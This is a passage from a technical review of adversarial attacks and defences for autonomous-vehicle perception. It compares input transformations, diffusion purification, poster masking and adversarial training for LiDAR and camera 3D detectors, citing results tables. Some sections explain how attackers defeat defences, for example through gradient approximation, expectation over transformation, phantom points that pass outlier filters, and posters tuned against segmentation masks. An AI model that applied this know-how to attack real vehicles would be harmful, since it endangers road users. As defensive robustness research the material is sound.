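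Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which mislead the attacker's search for harmful inputs without removing those inputs. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, using changes no larger than each defence was claimed to withstand. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of classifiers protected by Guo and others' transformations, or by random resizing and padding, to 0%.

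JPEG compression and reduced colour depth both round numbers. A rounding function looks like a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so its gradient tells the attacker nothing. But the rounded image g(x) is still very similar to the original x. The attacker can therefore apply the real transformation when running the classifier f, and treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

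Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it usually still finds an adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues called this method "backward pass differentiable approximation".

Random transformations require a different approach. If the defender resizes every image by a random amount, a gradient computed for one size may be useless for the next. The attacker doesn't know which size the defender will draw, but may know the range. Expectation over transformation (EOT), the method that makes a painted car work from many viewpoints, helps here too. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws:

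∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇f(t_i(x)),

where t is the random transformation and t_1 to t_k are k samples of it. The result is a perturbation that works against most of the draws.

Weak tests continued to make random defences look strong. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that defences that inject noise into a network often appear robust because their gradients are obfuscated. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as an attack doing more damage with one large step than with many small ones. Popovic and colleagues found that a defence can pass all five checks and still depend on obfuscated gradients.

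### Rotating, rounding and thinning a point cloud

Zhang and colleagues tested seven transformations on the eight detectors from their study. They mirrored the point cloud, enlarged it by 2.5%, rotated it by 22.5° about the vertical axis, rounded every coordinate to the nearest centimetre, or shifted each point by random noise of about 1 cm. The other two transformations were keeping a random 95% of the points and removing outliers.

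A classifier should give a photograph of a dog the same label after a small rotation, but a 3D detector's boxes should change when the sweep is rotated, because they include position and heading. A defence that rotates the sweep before detection therefore has to reverse the rotation on every box afterwards.

The researchers ran two versions of PGD, both allowing points to move up to 10 cm. In the first, the attacker computed the displacements on the undefended detector, and the defender then transformed the perturbed cloud. In the second, an adaptive attack, the attacker knew the transformation and computed gradients on the transformed cloud. The table gives mAP ratios in percent for PointPillars and for the average of all eight detectors.

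| Transformation | PointPillars, attacker unaware | PointPillars, attacker aware | Average, attacker unaware | Average, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.28 | 7.28 | 47.29 | 47.29 |
| Mirroring | 41.73 | 8.62 | 57.38 | 47.13 |
| Enlarging by 2.5% | 52.13 | 7.71 | 54.14 | 47.51 |
| Rotating by 22.5° | 59.52 | 7.66 | 59.88 | 47.80 |
| Rounding to 1 cm | 11.53 | 7.75 | 48.03 | 47.59 |
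| Random noise | 14.08 | 6.83 | 48.49 | 45.87 |
| Keeping 95% of points | 9.46 | 7.51 | 51.69 | 47.48 |
| Removing outliers | 9.38 | 7.08 | 47.75 | 44.21 |

Rotation defends PointPillars well only if the attacker doesn't expect it. It raises the mAP ratio from 7.28% to 59.52% against an unaware attacker, but the ratio is 7.66% when the attacker anticipates the rotation. Against an aware attacker, none of the seven transformations raised the average by more than about half a percentage point, and noise and outlier removal lowered it.

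Even the average gain against an unaware attacker depends heavily on one detector, PointPillars. Rotation raised the average across all eight detectors by 12.6 points, but by only 6.9 when PointPillars is excluded. PointPillars probably gains so much because it describes each point by its offset from the centre of a 16 cm pillar, and the attack does most of its damage through those offsets. Enlarging the scene by 2.5% shifts a point that is 20 m away by half a metre, roughly three pillars, and gives it a new offset. Rounding moves each coordinate by at most half a centimetre, too little to disturb a 10 cm displacement.

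Simple geometry shows why a known rotation fails. Let R be the rotation, X the point cloud and δ the attacker's displacements. The detector receives

R(X + δ) = RX + Rδ,

and a rotation doesn't change lengths, so each displacement in Rδ is exactly as long as before. The attacker can therefore make every change to the rotated scene that was possible in the original one. The defended detector is only as robust as the undefended detector would be on the same street seen at an angle. The same holds for mirroring, while enlarging the scene by 2.5% also stretches the attacker's 10 cm to 10.25 cm.

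Zhang and colleagues justify the adaptive test with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography. It holds that a system should be secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A fixed angle of 22.5° is part of the design, so the attacker should be assumed to know it. An angle drawn at random for every sweep would be more like a key, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test one. They used EOT only against the random noise, with the step

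X_a ← Clip[X_a − α · average of ∇J(t(X_a)) / ‖∇J(t(X_a))‖],

where t adds a fresh sample of noise and J is the quantity the attack minimises. This brought the average down to 45.87%, slightly below the undefended result.

Rotating the input by a random angle would probably make attacks harder without stopping them. The attacker would need displacements that work at many angles, and there are fewer of those. But physical attackers already have to make their patterns work from many angles.

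The adaptive results also don't show how robust the voxel detectors are, because gradients are unreliable in voxel models. SECOND with rotation kept 70.56% of its score, but perturbations from a segmentation network had already done far more damage to undefended SECOND.

### Deleted points and convincing phantoms

Input transformations for images try to clean up pixels that are all still present. An attack on a LiDAR can delete points, which no rotation or filter can recover. Zhang and colleagues also tested the seven transformations on deleted and added points, this time only against an attacker who did not know about them. The figures are average mAP ratios in percent.

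| Transformation | 2% of points deleted | 164 points added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.27 | 81.89 |
| Mirroring | 62.19 | 86.33 |
| Enlarging by 2.5% | 63.28 | 87.58 |
| Rotating by 22.5° | 63.03 | 86.36 |
| Rounding to 1 cm | 62.92 | 84.85 |
| Random noise | 62.23 | 84.60 |
| Keeping 95% of points | 61.98 | 85.12 |
| Removing outliers | 60.77 | 83.59 |

The undefended average for deleted points is slightly lower than the 62.50% in the main results, because PV-RCNN scored 61.35% here instead of 63.21%. The best transformation, enlarging the scene, raised the average by one point. The PA-AUG method did marginally better at 63.49%, but it changes the training data rather than the input. Random sampling and outlier removal made detection worse, because they delete more points from a cloud that has already lost its most useful ones.

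Transformations helped more against added points. Enlarging the scene raised PointRCNN from 72.86% to 92.54%. However, as with the rotation result for PointPillars, the attacker did not know about the defence. There is no adaptive test for added points, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain against an attacker who did.

Outlier removal did worst of the seven, although it seems well suited to this attack. Zhang and colleagues' version divides the sweep into 20 clusters and removes any point more than three standard deviations from its cluster's centre. On KITTI, a cluster holds about 6,000 points on average and can cover a large part of the street, so a few added points near a real object are not unusual within it.

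*Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) describes a more local transformation, statistical outlier removal, which deletes points that are unusually far from other points. It can remove stray points, but a phantom made from the points of a real car has none. The KITTI scanner spreads 64 beams over about 27° vertically, so neighbouring rows of points are about 11 cm apart on a car 15 m away and 37 cm apart on a pedestrian 50 m away. Only four or five rows hit a pedestrian 1.7 m tall at that distance. Because the pedestrian's points are farther apart, a threshold strict enough to delete a phantom car at 15 m would delete the pedestrian first.

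Another defence in their overview, salient point removal, computes which points most influence the network's gradient and deletes them, on the assumption that an attacker added them. For a 3D detector, this is almost the same procedure as Zhang and colleagues' deletion attack, which reduced the eight detectors' accuracy by more than a third on average. The defence would therefore help an attacker, unless the attacker's own points were so influential that the filter removed nothing else.

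### What filtering costs on clean data

A car would have to filter every lidar sweep, whether or not anyone is attacking it. In *Diffusion Models-Based Purification for Common Corruptions on Robust 3D Object Detection*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how two defences developed for point-cloud classifiers affect detection accuracy. DUP-Net removes statistical outliers and then adds points to fill the gaps. IF-Defense moves points to fit a reconstructed surface. The table gives average precision (AP) on clean KITTI data for vehicles at the moderate difficulty level.

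| Detector | No defence | DUP-Net | IF-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 78.4 | 54.2 | 59.4 |
| PointRCNN | 80.6 | 55.9 | 58.9 |
| PV-RCNN | 84.4 | 58.0 | 65.5 |

DUP-Net lowered PointPillars' score by 31% with no attacker present. The attack that added 164 points lowered it by about 10%, although that figure is an average over three object classes. DUP-Net also made PointPillars worse under all 19 kinds of natural data corruption in the study. In simulated snow, where stray points are common and a filter should help, AP fell from 36.5 without the defence to 26.2 with it.

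Cai and colleagues suggest that both methods delete distant objects because these have few points. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of deleting points from that of adding or moving them. It also covers only vehicles. Pedestrians are smaller and return fewer points at the same distance, so detection of pedestrians could well suffer more.

*Mirage* (2026) studies backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a hidden trigger in the training data and later uses it to make the detector fail. It argues that aggressive filtering would remove points from pedestrians and cyclists, who have few to begin with and are the people the attack endangers. It adds that these filters were designed for single objects of a few thousand points, while a driving scene has about 100,000, and that an attacker can shape a cluster of points to get past the filters.

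### Patches, posters and masks

Camera attacks that slightly change every pixel resemble the attacks on image classifiers, so compression is just as likely to disturb them and just as weak against an adaptive attacker. Patches and posters are harder to remove because JPEG compression mainly discards fine detail within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. In a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a poster 2 m wide and 8 m away is 300 pixels across, so its large shapes and colours survive.

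Wang and colleagues give indirect evidence for this. When they trained the generator for their asphalt-like AdvRoad posters, they varied the brightness and contrast and added random noise so that the posters would still work after printing. This training already covers some of the changes a defender might make. Wrinkles and partial covering usually only shifted the false box, while changes in overall colour, from lighting or inaccurate printing, weakened the attack more.

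Resizing an image can shift a camera detector's distance estimates, which doesn't matter for a classifier. The detector infers distance partly from an object's height in pixels, so if the defender enlarges the image by 5% without correcting for it, a car 30 m away appears to be 28.6 m away. For a 4 m car that points along the line of sight, the 1.4 m error reduces the IoU to 0.47, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. The defender can avoid this by adjusting the focal length in the detector's calculations. Fusion detectors need a similar correction because they use a fixed calibration to match LiDAR points with pixels, so rotating only the point cloud would misalign the data from the two sensors.

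A more targeted defence finds the patch and covers it. Wang and colleagues trained a small segmentation network to recognise posters, blanked out the area it marked, and then ran BEVDet. The table gives the attack success rate in percent for AdvRoad and for AdvPoster, the earlier and more conspicuous attack.

| Attack | No defence, within 2 m | Masking, within 2 m | No defence, within 0.5 m | Masking, within 0.5 m |
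|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPoster | 91.0 | 19.7 | 33.2 | 3.9 |
| AdvRoad | 62.6 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 7.1 |

Masking worked better than any of the point-cloud filters, but it left AdvRoad with about half of its success rate. AdvRoad had been the weaker of the two poster attacks, but it became the stronger under masking because a poster that looks like road is harder for the segmentation network to find. Wang and colleagues didn't optimise either poster to evade the segmentation network. Their poster generator is already trained against two networks, the detector and another that checks whether the image looks like road, and an attacker could add the segmentation network as a third.

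Masking also creates a new way to hide a vehicle. If the segmentation network marks part of a real vehicle as a poster, the defence blanks out that part of the image, and the detector may miss the vehicle. An attacker might try to cause this, for instance by sticking a poster-like pattern on the back of a van. A fusion detector could cope better because the LiDAR would still record points in the blanked area, but only if the detector doesn't depend on the camera to propose objects.

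### Rebuilding the scene with a diffusion model

Recent work tries to restore the original data instead of filtering it. This is called purification, and it usually relies on a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images or point clouds. Diffusion models are now the main choice. They add random noise to the input in many small steps,

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε,

where ε is fresh noise and β_t sets its strength at step t. A network then removes the noise one step at a time. The hope is that the noise drowns the adversarial pattern and that the network, having learned from clean data, rebuilds only what normally belongs in a scene. Too little noise leaves the pattern intact, and too much erases real content along with it.

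Running time is a serious problem for this approach, even on images. *DBLP* (2025) argues that slow purification rules out uses such as autonomous driving. Its own method, designed for speed, takes 0.2 seconds per image, which it presents as fast enough for real-time use. A KITTI scanner completes two sweeps in that time, and a car with six cameras would need 1.2 seconds to process its images one after another. Other refinements add computation. *NADD* (2026) describes earlier methods that run diffusion several times or use several models together, and it measures running times on an H100, a data-centre processor.

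Cai and colleagues' own method, LiDARPure, applies diffusion to whole LiDAR scenes. It divides the scene into cells (voxels or pillars) and purifies the points in each cell separately, using 50 denoising steps. The table shows how cell size affects the AP of PointPillars, averaged over the 19 corruptions, and the running time on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card.

| Purification | Seconds per sweep | Average AP |
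|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65.5 |
| Voxels, 0.1 m | 2.74 | 64.1 |
| Voxels, 0.2 m | 1.31 | 68.0 |
| Voxels, 0.3 m | 0.64 | 58.9 |
| Pillars, 0.15 m | 1.29 | 67.9 |
| Pillars, 0.2 m | 0.94 | 64.2 |
| Pillars, 0.3 m | 0.33 | 52.3 |

At its best settings, LiDARPure improved the average by 2.5 points and barely affected performance on clean data, where AP with voxels fell from 78.4 to 78.3. This is a large advance over DUP-Net. But it took 1.3 seconds per sweep, so a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 18 m before the detector received the purified data. None of the faster settings did better than leaving the data unpurified. Cai and colleagues accept that the method is too slow for real-time driving and suggest using it for slower robotics applications for now.

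These tests covered weather, sensor noise and similar faults, not deliberate attacks. The largest improvement was in snow, from 36.5 to 44.6. The method can generate more points where a few remain on a vehicle, but it can't restore areas that contain none, which is what a successful removal attack leaves behind.

*LiDAR-SPD* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence designed for attacks. It first projects the sweep onto a sphere around the sensor and removes inserted points that lie behind other surfaces, then uses diffusion to regenerate the scene. The paper reports that this reduces attack success rates on KITTI by 60%. The projection step relies on the fact that laser pulses don't pass through solid objects, so it doesn't depend on a phantom looking unusual. This step should help against points hidden behind a real car, but not against a phantom on an empty stretch of road in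 front of the sensor, where no surface would block the laser.

*Bounded Graph Conditioning for LiDAR 3D Object Detection Under Sensor Degradation* corrects each point using only its neighbours, without a generative model. This takes less computation and always gives the same result for the same input, but it can repair only small, local errors. It is also designed for degraded sensors, not for an attacker who adapts.

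### Can purification withstand an adaptive attack?

Purification makes the attacker's gradient hard to compute because a diffusion model is random and runs for many steps. Over a long chain of computations, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous. Athalye and colleagues found the same difficulty in 2018 in two of the seven defences they broke, both of which used generative models to clean the image. The attacker can get round this difficulty by replacing the purifier with a simpler approximation when computing the gradient, or by searching only among inputs that the purifier leaves unchanged.

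One of those two defences, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits under attack and was the only one of the seven that they broke just partially. They argue that its principle offers no protection and that the ideal attack failed in practice because the defence's generator was imperfect. This kind of robustness might disappear as generative models improve.

Diffusion models are newer and noisier, and researchers now study how to test them properly. *TARO* (2026), a purification method, cites two papers on the subject, by Lee and Kim (2023) and by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025). For LiDAR, LiDARPure's results on natural corruptions don't show whether the purifier would withstand an attack designed to exploit its weaknesses, because corruptions such as snow aren't designed to do that.

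Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, avoid both the long running time and the random noise. They work on range images, in which each row is a laser beam, each column a direction, and each pixel the measured distance. This gives the sweep a fixed grid, like a photograph. Their purifier, DU-AP, looks for the clean image Y_r that minimises

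½‖Y_n − Y_r‖² + λR(Y_r) + μ‖∇_h Y_r‖²,

where Y_n is the attacked image. The first term keeps the result close to the input, R measures how far it departs from a typical range image, and the last term penalises abrupt changes between horizontal neighbours. Five layers of a small network carry out five steps of this search. The network has 50,000 parameters, compared with 4 million in the segmentation network it protects, and the researchers ran it on a Jetson Orin, a computer made for vehicles and robots.

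On SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a label for every point, the strongest attack reduced the segmentation network's IoU from 0.647 to 0.417, and the purifier raised it to 0.575. On SemanticPOSS, recorded on a university campus, the purifier recovered 57% to 59% of the lost IoU, slightly less than the 60% the paper claims for all its tests.

The results from the team's own test vehicle are weaker than they look, because the purifier recovered less than a fifth of the score lost to the mildest attack. The researchers had no human labels for the 20-minute drive, so they treated the network's predictions on clean data as correct. Clean data would therefore score 1 by definition. The mildest attack lowered the score to 0.437, and the purifier raised it to 0.541.

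Gkillas and colleagues aimed their attack at the segmentation network and report no attack computed through the purifier, DU-AP. Such an attack should be easier than one on a diffusion model, because DU-AP is short, has no random steps and uses operations with usable gradients. Their results also cover only point labelling under small changes in distance, which leaves 3D box detection and added or missing objects untested.

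Even against this unaware attacker, purification sometimes did worse than retraining the network on adversarial examples. On SemanticPOSS, DU-AP did better than retraining on average, and it raised the IoU for people from 0.671 to 0.743, compared with 0.698 for retraining. But for cars, where the attack had cut the IoU from 0.787 to 0.417, DU-AP raised it to only 0.547, compared with 0.671 for retraining.

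## Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training changes the network instead of its input, so it doesn't delay detection in a moving car. The developer looks for parameters θ that keep the average loss low even when an attacker makes the worst change allowed by the limit ε. PGD only approximates that worst change, so the network's robustness depends on how good the attack used in training is.

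### How far it has come on images

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard combination of white-box and black-box attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent, as of April 2026, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255.

| Data and model | Clean images | Under attack |
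|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training from 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust model | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100, most robust model | 75.22 | 42.66 |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model is almost as accurate on clean images as an ordinary one, but it still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack. According to RobustBench, the model was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images. The KITTI training set for 3D detectors has 3,712 sweeps.

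### A loss with several parts

A classifier's loss measures one kind of error. A 3D detector's loss adds up several, so the objective becomes

min over θ of the average of [ max (L_cls + L_pos + L_size + L_head) ],

where the four terms measure errors in class, position, size and heading (the weights are left out here). A change to the sensor data that raises the sum may raise one term and lower another.

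In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) studied this conflict in 2D detectors, which draw flat boxes on photographs. For each image, they computed separate gradients for the classification loss and the localisation loss, which measures errors in the boxes' position and size. The two gradients differed in magnitude and often pointed in different directions.

Suppose brightening a pixel raises the classification loss by 3 units and lowers the localisation loss by 2. An attack that maximises the sum of the two losses will brighten the pixel, because the total rises by 1. But this makes the boxes easier to place, so the example does not train the network to resist attacks on localisation.

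The two tasks also depend on each other. They share most of the network, and non-maximum suppression uses both the scores and the boxes. In Zhang and Wang's tests, attacking either the labels or the boxes therefore made both less accurate.

Their training method keeps the two attacks separate. It starts from a random point within the limit and takes one step to raise the classification loss. It does the same for the localisation loss, then trains on whichever of the two images has the higher total loss. The table gives mAP in percent on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, with pixel values changed by up to 8 on a 0 to 255 scale. DAG and RAP are earlier attacks that Zhang and Wang did not use in training.

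| Training | Clean | Attack on labels | Attack on boxes | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| On label attacks | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| On box attacks | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| On attacks on the summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| On the worse of the two attacks | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

Training on attacks against the summed loss, the direct transfer from classification, gave the lowest clean score and did worse than the combined method in every column. This is odd in theory, because an attack on the sum can use any change within the limit, including the two that the combined method considers, so a perfect search would find examples at least as damaging. Zhang and Wang attribute the poor results to the conflicting gradients. However, they used only one step per attack, and a longer attack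 on the sum might have matched the combined method.

Making the detector robust also reduced its accuracy far more than it does for the best classifiers. The combined method lowered the detector's clean mAP by a third. On MS-COCO, a harder set with 80 classes, it raised the same detector's mAP under RAP from 2.8 to 16.5 but lowered its clean mAP from 39.8 to 27.8. Images with small objects remained difficult, which is a concern for driving because distant pedestrians appear small.

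*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) instead attributes the main obstacle to a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from adversarial ones. Its detector, RobustDet, uses specially designed convolutions to learn robust features from both. The two explanations are compatible, since both conflicts could occur in the same network.

A 3D box is defined by seven numbers instead of the four in a 2D box, which leaves more room for conflict. Zhang and Wang's measurements don't show how large the effect is in 3D. But Xie and colleagues found that some camera-based 3D detectors coped better with attacks on labels and others with attacks on position, so training against only one kind of attack would be risky.

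### The price of each attack step

Each attack step adds a forward and backward pass to every training step. One run through KITTI's training sweeps takes 7,424 of these pairs of passes with one attack step and 152,192 with 40.

Zhang and colleagues tested their eight LiDAR detectors with 40 steps of PGD and a limit of 10 cm, but retrained them with one step, which takes less computation, and a limit of 5 cm. For their iterative attacks, they set the step size to a thirtieth of the limit. If they kept that setting in training, the single step moved each point less than 2 mm from its random starting position, and the detectors were trained mostly on random noise.

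Training on one-step adversarial examples has given image classifiers little protection against iterative attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a network this way on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the training raised accuracy under a one-step attack from 27.2% to 74.5%. Under an iterative attack that pushed the network towards the least likely class, it raised accuracy only from 1.8% to 3.0%. They found no benefit from training on iterative examples.

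The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* attributes the apparent robustness from one-step training mainly to gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients.

One-step training can work better than this, though. *Fast is better than free* (2020) used one-step training from a random start, and RobustBench lists its classifier at 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is close to the 44.04% of the PGD-trained model from 2018, although the two used different networks. The robustness of Zhang and Wang's detectors also stayed fairly steady as the number of attack steps increased. Zhang and colleagues' choice of one step therefore doesn't prove that their training failed, but the results need a careful check for masked gradients.

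Camera-based 3D detectors may be harder to train on adversarial examples. When Zhu and colleagues attacked such detectors with a single step, some recovered slightly as the limit on pixel changes rose to 4 and 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. They attribute this to an irregular loss, which makes a large step overshoot the harmful region. Training with such steps would therefore use weak examples.

### Eight LiDAR detectors after retraining

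Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training and with their own variant, balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT). BAFT trains on clean and adversarial versions of each sweep and gives more weight to whichever is harder at the moment. It first converts the two losses into shares that add up to 1:

p_clean, p_adv = softmax(−L_clean, −L_adv).

The version with the larger loss gets the smaller share. Each version then receives the weight

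w = −(1 − p)^γ · log p + ζ,

with γ = 2 and ζ = 0.5, and the program scales the two weights so that they add up to 1. If the clean loss is 1 and the adversarial loss is 2, for instance, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and the final weights are 0.30 and 0.70. The constant ζ keeps the easier version from dropping out of training altogether.

The table gives mAP in percent on KITTI. In the attack, points could move by up to 10 cm.

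| Detector | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | Clean, BAFT | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, adversarial | Attacked, BAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.64 | 65.62 | 70.35 | 49.30 | 84.99 | 77.27 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 74.36 | 73.19 | 76.61 | 59.67 | 69.71 | 78.42 |
| PDV | 75.91 | 71.65 | 74.34 | 46.77 | 87.61 | 76.61 |
| Part-A² | 74.85 | 72.68 | 74.12 | 56.22 | 83.29 | 82.11 |
| PointPillars | 67.22 | 64.69 | 65.16 | 4.90 | 47.16 | 44.94 |
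| PV-RCNN | 71.03 | 73.31 | 75.23 | 35.37 | 60.53 | 67.48 |
| 3DSSD | 71.48 | 69.90 | 71.33 | 13.63 | 34.67 | 31.81 |
| PointRCNN | 72.62 | 70.94 | 72.27 | 10.49 | 38.36 | 35.24 |

Adversarial training lowered the average clean mAP by about 2 points, from 72.1 to 70.2, which is small compared with the loss in Zhang and Wang's 2D detectors. Every detector had a higher clean score with BAFT than with adversarial training, and three scored higher with BAFT than with ordinary training.

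The most believable gains are in the last four rows. On average, adversarial training raised those detectors' mAP under attack from 16 to 45 and lowered their mAP on clean data by less than one point. PointPillars improved the most, keeping 73% of its clean score under attack, up from 7%. The test attack also moved points twice as far as the training attack. By contrast, Kurakin and colleagues found that classifiers trained with a fixed perturbation limit became robust only to that limit, and recommended drawing the limit at random for each example.

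### Why would a detector do better under attack?

After adversarial training, SECOND's mAP was 65.62 on clean data and 84.99 under attack. PDV and Part-A² also scored higher under attack than on clean data. The scores under attack don't measure robustness, because an attacker can always leave the point cloud unchanged, so SECOND's worst-case mAP is at most 65.62. The attack's 40-step search found displacements that made the objects easier to detect.

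Kurakin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a classifier that got 76.6% of clean images right and 88.7% of attacked ones. They called the effect label leaking. The one-step attack they tested used the true label to compute the change to each image, and the change was so regular that the network could learn to recognise it and use it as a clue to the label.

Something similar may have happened to the 3D detectors. The attack uses the true boxes to compute how each point should move, so the displacements could form a pattern that marks where the objects are. This is an inference, as Zhang and colleagues present the scores as a gain in robustness. In their test with PDV, mAP under attack was 87.61 after adversarial training but 72.48, slightly below its clean score, when they trained on the simple sum of the clean and adversarial losses. This fits the inference, because a network that also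 has to detect objects in clean data can rely less on clues from the attack.

However, label leaking doesn't explain everything. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, it disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because these make more varied changes, but Zhang and colleagues used an iterative attack with 40 steps. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even for attacks that did not use the true label. It argues that the effect can always occur after one-step training, because a step along the gradient may then lower the loss instead of raising it.

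Zhang and colleagues' method of attacking voxel detectors suggests another possible cause. After either kind of retraining, only the four voxel detectors ever scored higher under attack than on clean data. For these detectors, the researchers had reversed every step of the attack, a correction they had found by trial and error on networks with ordinary training. If retraining made the gradient reliable again, each of the 40 reversed steps would move the points in the direction that lowers the loss, so the attack would be using the true boxes to help the detector.

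Results for ordinary SECOND had already shown that a reversed attack can help a detector with large voxels. This explanation fits the pattern across detectors better than label leaking alone, but is also an inference. To test it, researchers could attack the retrained detectors without reversing the steps, or use displacements computed on another network. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of training methods includes neither test, so it doesn't show how robust the retrained voxel detectors are.

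### Training with deleted and added points

Zhang and colleagues also trained the detectors on sweeps with 2% of the points deleted. This raised the average mAP under the deletion attack from 45.0 to 51.2, and BAFT gave almost the same result. No detector did better under attack than on clean data, so these figures don't have the same problem. The clean average also rose, from 72.1 to 72.7 with adversarial training and to 74.3 with BAFT. The deletions apparently worked as ordinary data augmentation, teaching the detectors to recognise objects from fewer points.

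Training with 164 added points had very different effects on different detectors. The table again gives mAP in percent.

| Detector | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | Clean, BAFT | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, adversarial | Attacked, BAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DSSD | 71.48 | 36.00 | 54.67 | 59.23 | 35.96 | 53.54 |
| PointRCNN | 72.62 | 36.93 | 63.14 | 56.80 | 30.35 | 54.54 |
| Average of the other six | 72.17 | 71.72 | 72.45 | 62.52 | 69.34 | 68.62 |

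Adversarial training halved the scores of 3DSSD and PointRCNN on clean data and made both detectors much worse under the attack they had trained on. BAFT recovered part of the lost performance, but both still did worse under attack than with ordinary training. BAFT raised the average score under attack from 61.4 to 65.0, so a developer who looked only at that average would miss the decline in these two detectors.

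Zhang and colleagues don't explain the collapse. It occurred in the two detectors that read raw points, and such detectors make predictions from a reduced sample of the cloud. The 164 added points are only about 0.14% of a sweep, but they could make up a larger share of that sample. BAFT's partial recovery also suggests that the networks had adapted to clouds with added points and no longer performed well on clean ones.

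### Attacks that were not in the training data

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each kind of attack and tested it against that same kind, but real attackers can choose a different kind of attack.

When a network is trained on examples whose points are shifted by up to 5 cm, every training point lies within 5 cm of a real reflection. A laser attack can put a phantom car on an empty stretch of road, where the nearest real reflection may be metres away, or remove nearly all the points from a sector 20° wide. Both changes far exceed the training limit, and the training data has no examples in which the network must ignore a well-formed car or detect an object that has hardly any points left.

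Adding these attacks to the training data would not necessarily solve the problem. If an attack removes all of a pedestrian's points and the true box stays in the labels, training rewards the network for guessing boxes in empty space. If the developer deletes the box, the network learns to predict no object there. For phantoms, the correct label is clear, but the points can look exactly like those of a real, partly hidden car. Sun, Cao and colleagues had already tried retraining on injected points and got only a modest improvement.

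The tests with unfamiliar attacks in 2D detection were more encouraging. Zhang and Wang's combined method greatly improved results under DAG and RAP, and it also resisted attacks computed on other detectors. But these attacks stayed within the same limit as the training examples, so the tests covered new search methods but no new kind of change, such as a patch.

Zhang and colleagues tested BAFT on five simulated LiDAR faults. They dropped half of the scanner's 64 beams, removed half of the points on each object, added snow, shifted every point by random noise of about 6 cm, or added stray points like those another car's LiDAR might cause. BAFT generally did better than ordinary training. With missing beams, for instance, training on deleted points raised SECOND's mAP by 3.12 points. This is useful evidence that the training carries over to other disturbances, but the faults were random rather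 than chosen to exploit a detector's weaknesses.

### Training against physical objects

Adversarial training may work better against physical objects than against lasers, because an object stays visible to the sensors. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier rooftop attacks succeeded because detectors had no relevant training data, and that adding such data would help.

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, tested this on MMF, a fusion detector. They designed a coloured object for the roof of a car and simulated both its camera image and its LiDAR points. A single object had to work on every vehicle in the dataset. To hide the car underneath, the program minimised the sum of

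−IoU(b, b*) · log(1 − score(b))

over all candidate boxes b that overlapped the car's true box b*. This puts the most pressure on boxes that are both well placed and confident. A second term raised the scores of boxes where there was no object at all.

The attack worked mainly through the camera. It was very weak when the researchers optimised the object only against the LiDAR part of the network, and much stronger when they attacked the image part. They also found that a detector using both images and LiDAR was more vulnerable than one using LiDAR alone.

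Defending two sensors means covering more cases, because an attacker may target either one or both, and the altered features can interact where the network combines them. Simulating and optimising a new object for every training step would also take too long. Tu and colleagues therefore used "free" adversarial training, which keeps one object throughout and strengthens its attack slightly at each step while the detector learns to resist it. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a classifier trained with the original version of this method at 41.47% accuracy under attack, not far below the 44.04% for PGD training on the same kind of network.

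Tu and colleagues combined adversarial training with feature denoising, which filters disturbances inside the network. They report a significant gain in robustness, and the defended detector could still largely detect cars with adversarial objects on their roofs. This is some of the best evidence for adversarial training in 3D detection, because the detector was trained against objects that an attacker could build. The evidence covers only rooftop objects of limited size, with no transparent or reflective materials.

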